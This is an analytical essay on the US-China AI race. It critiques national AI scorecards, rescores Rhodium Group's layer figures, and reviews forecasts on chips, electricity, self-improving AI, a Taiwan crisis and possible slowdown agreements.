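The data can also be old. Zentner's talent scores draw on MacroPolo's counts, which end in 2022. In those counts, nearly two-thirds of elite researchers worked at American organisations and about 10% at Chinese ones. "Elite" means that a leading conference chose their papers for talks, and these researchers are a much smaller group than all the conference's authors. By 2025, more of that full group worked in China than in the United States.

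Li and Yin weight research and industry at 20% each, technical performance and talent at 15% each, and the other three dimensions at 10% each. Policy and governance is weighted at only 10%, yet it accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point American lead, as much as industry does. The United States scores so well on policy partly because its federal and state governments have passed many more AI laws, which some developers would consider a handicap. None of the seven dimensions is devoted to chips or electricity.

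Giving every input equal weight is also a choice. BCG scores energy by averaging two indicators, including the price of electricity, and intellectual property by averaging six, including the ability of a country's best models. If a reader then averaged the scores for all six enablers, the price of electricity would count for a twelfth of the total, three times as much as the ability of the models, although electricity makes up only about 7% of the annual cost of an American AI data centre.

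### Offsets, double counting and allies

Adding scores assumes that strength in one input makes up for weakness in another. Zentner gives China 4 and the United States 3.5 for scaling capacity, although she writes that the United States has more than 60% of the world's data centre capacity and that China is short of the advanced chips used to train frontier models. China's power supply outweighs its chip shortage in her score, but in a data centre extra power cannot replace missing chips.

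The nine-factor chart has the same weakness. A country with 10 points each for packaging, memory, servers and networking, and none for wafers, would score 40 out of 50 on hardware even though it couldn't make any AI chips.

Morgan Stanley's Chan and colleagues offer a reason to let strength in one input partly offset weakness in another. They accept that Chinese chips are about two generations behind, but argue that better packaging, server design and networking narrow the gap in complete systems. They estimate that the best Chinese chips can match the processors Nvidia makes for China on the cost of producing each piece of text. The argument is fair for inference but weaker for training, and the comparison leaves out Nvidia's newest products, which American companies can buy.

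Double counting is harder to spot. BCG counts technology companies' capital spending under capital and data centre capacity under compute, although much of that spending pays for data centres. It ranks researchers partly by whether they wrote leading papers, then counts highly cited papers again under intellectual property. That category also includes the ability of a country's models, which is largely a result of its chips, money and researchers. Related indicators like these give extra weight to whatever they have in common.

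A score also depends on how it counts production in allied countries. Zentner gives the United States 4 out of 5 for its supply chain, even though she notes that Taiwan makes nearly 90% of the advanced chips that AI needs. Her score counts Taiwan's factories almost as if they were American. Rhodium Group mainly counts where companies make things, so it gives the United States only 0.7 out of 4 for semiconductors and China 0.6. That makes the two countries look nearly equal in chips, although the United States has about seven times as much compute.

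The same focus on production affects the scores for industrial robots. Rhodium Group gives China 1.3 and the United States and its allies 2.5. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, so its score would be about 2.4 if only installations counted.

### Rescoring eight layers

Rhodium Group's figures show the United States, its allies and China separately, so they are well suited to testing how much the method matters. The scores run from 0 to 4 and mostly reflect shares of world supply. The allies are the other G7 countries, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

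| Layer | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The next table combines these scores in three ways, by adding them, multiplying them or taking the smallest. It first weights all eight layers equally, then counts only the four that matter most for building frontier models (energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and AI models), again with equal weights.

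| Layers counted | Rule | United States | China | United States with allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Sum | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.2 |
| All eight | Product | 0.05 | 24.7 | 89.4 |
| All eight | Smallest | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Four | Sum | 6.9 | 5.8 | 10.3 |
| Four | Product | 3.3 | 2.3 | 34.8 |
| Four | Smallest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

When all eight layers are counted, China beats the United States under every rule. When only four are counted, the United States leads on the sum and the product, and the two countries tie on the smallest score. With all eight layers included, the United States would overtake China on the sum only if each of those four counted about four times as much as each of the others.

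Including the allies changes the result more than changing the weights does. The combined bloc beats China in five of the six rows. The exception is the row that uses the smallest score across all eight layers, because even together the allies supply few of the raw materials. The United States would match China on the eight-layer sum if it could count on just over half of its allies' scores.

Some of the results in the table are less precise than they look. China's eight-layer product is more than 500 times that of the United States, mostly because the United States scores 0.1 for both raw materials and devices. Each of those scores could have been anything from 0.05 to 0.15 before rounding, so rounding alone could change the American product ninefold.

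The tied scores of 0.6 are for different years. The American score reflects the power likely to be available for data centres in 2030, while the Chinese score reflects current chip production. China's chip score also includes the older chips used in cars and appliances, for which China scores 1.7. For the most advanced chips, it scores only 0.3.

China's narrow lead in Rhodium Group's score for AI models comes from the popularity of its open-weight models. The score combines a measure of ability with each country's share of open-weight downloads, which Rhodium Group puts at 41% for Chinese models and 31% for American ones in 2025. If the score is a simple average, both countries must have scored about 3.8 out of 4 for ability, and a lag of several months would have had almost no effect on the result.

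### Is AI only as strong as its weakest input?

ARI judges a country by its scarcest input rather than by the sum of its inputs. It applies this rule to data and people as well as to chips and power, reasoning that even a powered data centre cannot produce a model without data to train it on and people to build it.

The rule works well for chips and power. ARI cites estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and Chinese ones about 140. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but its data centres used less. A model that added chips and power together would not have shown this.

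Data fits the rule less well, because developers can often replace one kind with another. ARI distinguishes the trillions of pieces of raw text that give a model general knowledge from the millions of selected examples that teach it to follow instructions. A third kind, made up of tasks with solutions or simulated environments, trains a model to reason.

China has over a billion internet users, while the United States has 316 million. Chinese AI companies face about five copyright lawsuits over training data, and American companies face at least 47. But American platforms collect data from nearly every country. Neither country's disadvantage seems large enough to stop it. Chinese developers can read most American websites, and they can use answers from American models when they lack good examples of their own.

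The number of researchers isn't a fixed limit either, because people and chips can partly replace each other. A shortage of one input can also weaken another, which a scorecard that rates each input separately can't show. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all stem from its shortage of compute, according to Rhodium Group. Researchers who can run few experiments learn less, and the most ambitious may leave for a better-equipped competitor.

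Better algorithms are the clearest exception. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses a technique called Attention Residuals, which reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra compute. That is worth nearly as much as a quarter more chips, so chips alone do not set the limit. But China would need about nine such gains, all unavailable to American developers, to make up for a sevenfold gap in compute.

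Recent history also counts against a strict version of the rule. Rhodium Group found that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies did in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. If the scarcest input determined the quality of a country's models, Chinese models should have fallen further behind. Instead, they had drawn closer by the summer of 2026. Rented and smuggled chips explain part of this, and they fit the rule because they are extra compute that the spending figures miss. Better algorithms and distillation also contributed, but they don't fit the rule because they improve models without adding compute.

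A more accurate model would apply the rule only inside the data centre, then multiply the result by the efficiency of the methods. If a country has 10 units of chips and enough power for 60, its data centres can do 10 units of work. Doubling the power would not change that, but methods 25% more efficient would raise the final result to 12.5.

The smallest-input rule can also mislead when applied to things that aren't inputs. In Li and Yin's index, the lowest American score is for how far AI has spread through society, at 41% of the maximum. China's lowest is for research and development, at about 52%. The rule would put China ahead, but limited public use of AI doesn't stop an American laboratory from training a better model.

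Raw materials are a more serious case. The United States scores 0.1 for them in Rhodium Group's figures but still has most of the world's AI compute, because it can import what it lacks. That lack would become a limit if China stopped selling. For inputs a country buys abroad, the rule is better at showing how much damage a cut-off could do than at measuring what the country can produce today.

### What a scorecard can be good for

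The parts of a scorecard are usually more useful than the total. Rhodium Group's raw material scores, 3.0 for China and 0.3 for the United States and its allies combined, show that the United States and its allies are vulnerable in raw materials. Separate scores also help in thinking about how each side's position might change. In a 2035 scenario that goes badly for the United States, Rhodium Group raises China's share of advanced chip production from 7% to 25%, which would lift China's score for those chips from 0.3 to 1.0.

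A scorecard can also track progress if it keeps the same measures over time. BCG reports that China has narrowed the gap in compute since 2024, but BCG has revised some of its indicators since then and uses total data centre capacity as a proxy for AI compute. Customs records show the United States taking a growing share of new AI chips, so a reader who saw only BCG's summary would get the direction of change wrong.

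A better scorecard would first state what it is meant to predict. Training a frontier model, serving a billion users and building a drone fleet need different inputs, so a country could lead at one and trail at another. For each purpose, the scorecard would give quantities in real units, such as H100-equivalents and gigawatts, with a range and a date, and would separate projections for 2030 from current measurements. It would combine chips and power by taking the smaller of the computing a country's chips can do and the computing its electricity can support, given how much power those chips use, and would list the models' ability as a result rather than another input.

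It would also show what each country makes for itself, what it can buy from allies and what a rival could cut off. If its makers wanted a single number, they could publish the share of reasonable weightings under which each country comes first. A country that came first under nearly all of them would have a convincing claim to the lead, while an overall score like 73 to 72 would show up as a tie.

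## Which country is forecast to lead, and when could that change?

Most forecasters expect the United States to lead in frontier AI until about 2030, because it has far more chips. They disagree about the 2030s, when China may be able to make its own advanced chips and a shortage of electricity may hold back the United States. Much also depends on whether AI that improves itself makes an early lead permanent, in which case China's strengths in energy and manufacturing could come too late to matter.

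### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project expected a small American lead. In *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. China steals American methods and finished models, but never enough to close the gap.

The AI Futures Project explained the short lag by how each country would divide its chips. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expected those shares to last through 2027. But it assumed that China would put 10% of the world's chips into one national project, while the largest American project would have 15 to 20%. The American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. If compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year, that is a lead of three to six months.

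The group placed the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, too early for China to make enough good chips. It agreed that China would be "in a strong position" if the period came in the 2030s. It estimated that China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its controls poorly. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment, could delay that until the late 2030s.

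Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two possible outcomes. If the United States stops chip smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. If it does not, Chinese models would be only a few months behind, and China might gain more than the United States by adopting AI faster. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

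A lead of close to two years would require American companies to keep their methods secret, in addition to tighter chip controls. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so that gap equals 18 to 21 months of growth. But if Chinese developers learned of every new method immediately, and better methods tripled what each chip could do every year, the same gap would put them only about 11 months behind. Since May, the United States has restricted foreign rentals and American developers have acted against distillation, so Anthropic's first outcome has become more likely.

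Dan Wang once favoured China to lead in the long run, provided it could get enough chips. In his Hoover Institution essay, he also cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

Wang changed his mind over the past year. His first reason is the widening gap in compute, but he also cites problems within China. Founders remember how Beijing turned on Jack Ma and other technology entrepreneurs in 2020. The government wants laboratories to buy Chinese chips even when foreign ones are better. Unemployment is high and consumers spend little. These problems matter more in the long run than the chip shortage, because new chip factories would not solve them. However, Wang's evidence for them is weaker. He notes that China's main share index has fallen 12% this year, but four Chinese AI start-ups raised about $27 billion in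 the first eight months of 2026.

Elon Musk expects China to win even on compute, partly because of its electricity supply. Epoch AI thinks problems with chipmaking and software hold China back, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

A rough calculation shows how soon Musk could be right. Suppose Huawei made 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range, and then doubled its output every year. Both assumptions are generous. Huawei would pass Nvidia in 2033 if Nvidia's output stayed at 100 million a year, or in 2034 if it grew by 30% a year from 2030. China would need longer still to have more chips in total.

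Zhang Xiaorong, who directs the Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute in Beijing, also thinks electricity favours China. He argues in Li's article for the state newspaper Global Times that the country's unified grid, long-distance lines and renewable energy are "a systemic answer" to AI's demand for power. China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines by July 2026. Zhang says developers can train models in western China, where wind and solar power are cheap. He doesn't say when this would put China ahead.

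The same article includes an official projection that China's computing centres will use around 800 billion kilowatt-hours by 2030, up from about 170 billion in 2025. That is more than the 649 billion that Li gives for American data centres. If Chinese hardware still needed 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, those 800 billion would do only as much as 320 billion in the United States, which would then have about twice as much computing power. Rystad Energy expects China to fall well short of the official projection, with data centres using about 2.3% of the country's electricity in 2030 instead of 6%.

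### How earlier forecasts turned out

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in May 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. It argued that a chip shortage limits a whole industry more than any single project. The prediction was wrong about overall ability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was about seven months behind the best American models. Only rankings based on users' votes showed the two countries nearly level.

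RAND's other argument, that export controls would hurt China more as training runs grew, has been more successful. RAND estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which would use more energy and make the work harder to coordinate. The gap between American and Chinese models has widened since the summer of 2026, as this argument would suggest. But China also lost access to some rented chips and some answers from American models during that time, so the size of training runs may not be the cause.

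*AI 2027* came closer to the truth, though the lag it forecast was a little too short. Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would begin gathering its chips into a national project this year, but they are still divided among dozens of developers, which may partly explain the longer lag.

The group's forecast of chip shares has held up fairly well. According to Epoch AI's customs data, the United States has 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 and China has about 10%. Counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise China's share to about 14%, close to the 15% forecast. The RAND and AI Futures predictions about models were both too favourable to China, but two forecasts are too few to show a general bias, and the AI Futures forecast has two years left to run.

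Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy have been less reliable. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that he expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's paper gave 2028.

### Rhodium Group's two versions of 2035

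In its August report, Rhodium Group imagined a good and a bad future for the United States and its allies. In "Winning", these countries combine their markets, keep Chinese equipment out of critical networks, find other sources of minerals and build power plants faster. In "Game Over", the United States quarrels with its allies and gives up export controls in exchange for minerals. Power shortages limit its data centres, and by 2035 China has technology comparable to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

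The table gives Rhodium Group's scores, from 0 to 4, for each layer of the industry. The first number in each pair is for the United States and its allies together, and the second is for China. The totals are simple sums.

| Layer | 2026 | "Winning" in 2035 | "Game Over" in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
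| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Connectivity | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| Applications and services | 3.1 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.3 |
| Total | 17.2 / 13.9 | 20.9 / 10.9 | 13.6 / 18.3 |

In "Game Over", China overtakes the United States and its allies in AI models, although they still make more of the world's chips and have more cloud computing. Rhodium Group reasons that AI will increasingly learn from machines at work, so China's factories, cars and robots would supply data that American developers lack. There is little sign of this yet, since most of China's industrial robots repeat fixed programs.

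Rhodium Group calls the scenarios a choice, says they "are not predictions" and assigns them no probabilities. In each one, nearly everything goes the same way, but a mixture is more likely. For example, the United States could build enough power plants but fall out with its allies, or China could master lithography but still find foreign markets closed to its products.

### The argument from timing

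Most of these forecasts imply that chips and capital will matter most in the next few years, while China cannot make enough chips and American companies can still power most of theirs. They also imply that energy and manufacturing will matter more later, if American data centres outgrow the grid and Chinese factories improve.

| Period | Binding constraint in the United States | Binding constraint in China | Country favoured | Basis |
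|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | Deliveries of chips and memory | Advanced chips, including the memory inside them | United States | Current shortages |
| 2028 to 2030 | Electricity, especially grid connections, turbines and transformers | Advanced chips | United States, by less if power runs short | Projections of demand and production |
| 2031 to 2035 | Electricity, if construction stays slow | Lithography, or money and customers if China masters it | Uncertain | Long-range judgement |

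The American constraint looks easier to remove than the Chinese one, so the last row does not automatically favour China. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build, so a power shortage that began in 2028 could ease in the early 2030s if construction started soon, and American companies can afford the construction. China can't buy EUV machines at any price while the export controls last, so it must develop its own.

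A forecaster's view of timing can matter more than any of the measurements. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of leading if the decisive period comes before 2030, and a 50% chance if it comes later. A forecaster who thinks the early date is 80% likely would give the United States an 82% chance overall, while one who thinks it is 20% likely would give it 58%, based on the same facts about chips and power.

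Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds two other sources of disagreement: how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Together with the question of whether AI will reach superintelligence (ability far beyond that of people), and with two possible answers to each, these produce eight possible worlds. If copying is hard and superintelligence is near, the United States should put most of its effort into the frontier. If copying is easy and progress levels off, spreading American systems abroad matters more. The essay recommends policies that would work in several of these worlds, because nobody knows which one is coming.

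### Would self-improving AI make a lead permanent?

AI already helps build its successors by writing code and running experiments. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum from this kind of help to models that build the next generation without people. It considers fully autonomous self-improvement not yet possible but thinks it may be close.

Anthropic's case for strict controls depends on AI-assisted research multiplying an advantage in compute. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and its improved models then help it find more methods faster. Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects only ordinary progress.

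Both sides use "lead" to mean either a gap in time or a gap in progress. Suppose American developers reach full self-improvement eight months before Chinese developers, and the Americans' research then becomes five times as fast. In those eight months, they would make as much progress as they would have made in 40 months at the old pace.

| Pace of research after full self-improvement | American lead when China reaches the same point, in months of progress at the old pace | Time China then needs to reach the level the United States has at that moment |
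|---|---|---|
| Unchanged in both countries | 8 | 8 months |
| 5 times as fast in both | 40 | 8 months |
| 5 times as fast in the United States, twice as fast in China | 40 | 20 months |

In the second case, the gap in ability is five times as large as in the first, but China is still only eight months behind. The lead would be decisive only if the United States used those months to gain an advantage China could not later undo, such as a military one. In the third case, China has too few chips to speed up as much as the United States, so it falls further behind each month. Export controls would therefore matter both before and after AI began to improve itself.

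The AI Futures Project's model implies a much stronger effect. If research went 25 times as fast, as it does in that model, eight months would yield nearly 17 years of progress at the old pace. This assumes that the full speed-up arrives at once, that new discoveries do not become harder to make, and that China can't copy the results. If China stole a finished self-improving model, the lead would shrink to the time the theft took, although China would still need chips to run it. American laboratories have given conflicting reports of how much AI has helped so far, and these do not settle how large the speed-up will be.

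Ding doubts that even a large lead in models would change the balance of power quickly. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through new weapons. Ding cites a small OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. Its three engineers had to reorganise their jobs around directing agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by AI. A whole economy would need much longer to adapt.

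The history is good evidence about technologies that people had to install and learn to use, but weaker evidence about AI that could do some of the installing itself, a possibility that ChinAI discusses only briefly. Amodei's changing dates also do not show that transformative AI is far away, since laboratories already give AI a growing share of their own research.

How quickly AI spreads probably depends on what it is used for. Software can change almost at once. Anthropic reports that after Firefox's developers gained access to its Mythos Preview model, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could find them just as fast, so a lead of a few months could matter a lot in cyber operations. In manufacturing, companies must still buy machines and retrain workers, so a lead of a few months would matter much less.

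If the benefits of AI spread slowly, countries that adopt it well should gain more than those that invent it first. Ding thinks China adopts new technology more slowly than its reputation suggests, so slow diffusion may favour China less than many people assume. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. Wide use also requires chips. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that a country with ten times as much compute can put ten times as many of them to work. Slow diffusion would therefore weaken the case for an American victory by 2028, but it would not show that China will win later.

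### A crisis over Taiwan

Both countries depend on chips from Taiwan, and a war or blockade could interrupt the supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others, then modelled the effects of a Taiwan crisis and of a split between the US and Chinese economies. The estimate measures damage to each economy as a whole, so it is a poor guide to which country would lead in AI afterwards.

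American AI could suffer more than that figure suggests. Taiwan makes most of the chips that American AI uses, and a conflict over the island would threaten the future of the American AI industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Chinese developers already get a large part of their compute from chips made in mainland factories, which might keep running during a conflict.

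If chip deliveries to the United States stopped, it would still be far ahead at first because its installed chips would keep working. About 43 million H100-equivalents will have been sold by the end of 2026, counting only Nvidia's chips for this year. If they are divided as in Epoch AI's customs data, the United States would have about 31 million and China about 4 million. Huawei would need 30 years to make up the difference at its present output, or 18 months if it made 18 million a year. A crisis in the 2030s could therefore help China much more than one in 2027.

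China might also gain control of Taiwan's exports without a war. Rhodium Group sees an elevated risk of serious pressure short of war while President Trump is in office, and is watching whether Beijing could gain more say over shipments of valuable chips. Such control would harm the United States more than a halt to all shipments, because China might keep receiving chips while American companies waited. But Taiwan's factories depend on equipment from the United States and its allies, so China could not count on running them for long without those countries' cooperation.

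China could cause a smaller shock by cutting off its own exports of chipmaking supplies. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use comes from China, as does about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even the 5% share matters, because a factory can stop if it runs out of one material that it can't quickly replace.

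### Other events that could overturn the forecasts

A breakthrough in Chinese lithography would remove the main reason for expecting an American lead. The AI Futures Project forecasts that China could catch up in chipmaking between the early 2030s and 2040, depending on how well the United States enforces its controls. Wang estimates that it will take at least another decade, which would mean 2036 or later.

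A working EUV lithography machine would not immediately give China plentiful chips. CXMT reportedly took about two years to bring its new high-bandwidth memory to mass production, and its yields are still poor. Lithography machines are harder to make than this memory, and SMIC would have to build a production process around them. News of a Chinese EUV prototype should therefore change forecasts for the following year less than forecasts for several years later.

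A fall in American investment would also give China time to catch up, but catching up would take years. Rhodium Group expects China to spend $193 billion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 39% more than this year. If Chinese spending kept growing at that rate, and the six American companies that S&P follows spent $650 billion a year, half of what S&P forecasts for 2027, China would outspend them from 2031. But a dollar buys 3.4 times as much computing speed from Nvidia as from Huawei. If that ratio stayed the same, China would not add more compute per year than the American companies until 2035.

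A slowdown in American data centre construction would hurt China too. Hsiao (2026), in *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*, reports a Bloomberg Economics analysis of what would happen if the Democrats' victory in November caused one. China could lose more economically than it gained strategically, because its growth this year depends heavily on hardware exports, and American data centres account for much of the demand. Weaker growth would leave Beijing with less money for its chip industry.

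The two governments could also agree to slow down. Opponents often argue that China would keep racing if the United States held back, but Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls that one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. The Kritik Bakis essay calls mutual restraint plausible if both sides fear losing control of superintelligence, but predicts that a deal would be fragile because each side would find it hard to check on the other and could gain by cheating.

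The effect on leadership would depend on what the agreement limited. If it capped how capable models could be, Chinese developers would reach the cap several months after American ones, and the gap in models would close. A limit on the chips used for each training run would also help China, because it would reduce American developers' advantage. If both countries agreed to expand their compute at the same percentage rate, the American advantage would stay the same. China could also use a pause to build chip factories, and the United States could use it to build power plants, unless the agreement covered those too.

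The United States would have to decide what to do about export controls during the talks. Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make China more willing to negotiate on safety. Ding expects tighter controls to make cooperation harder, especially if the two countries wanted to verify an agreement with monitoring devices built into the chips.
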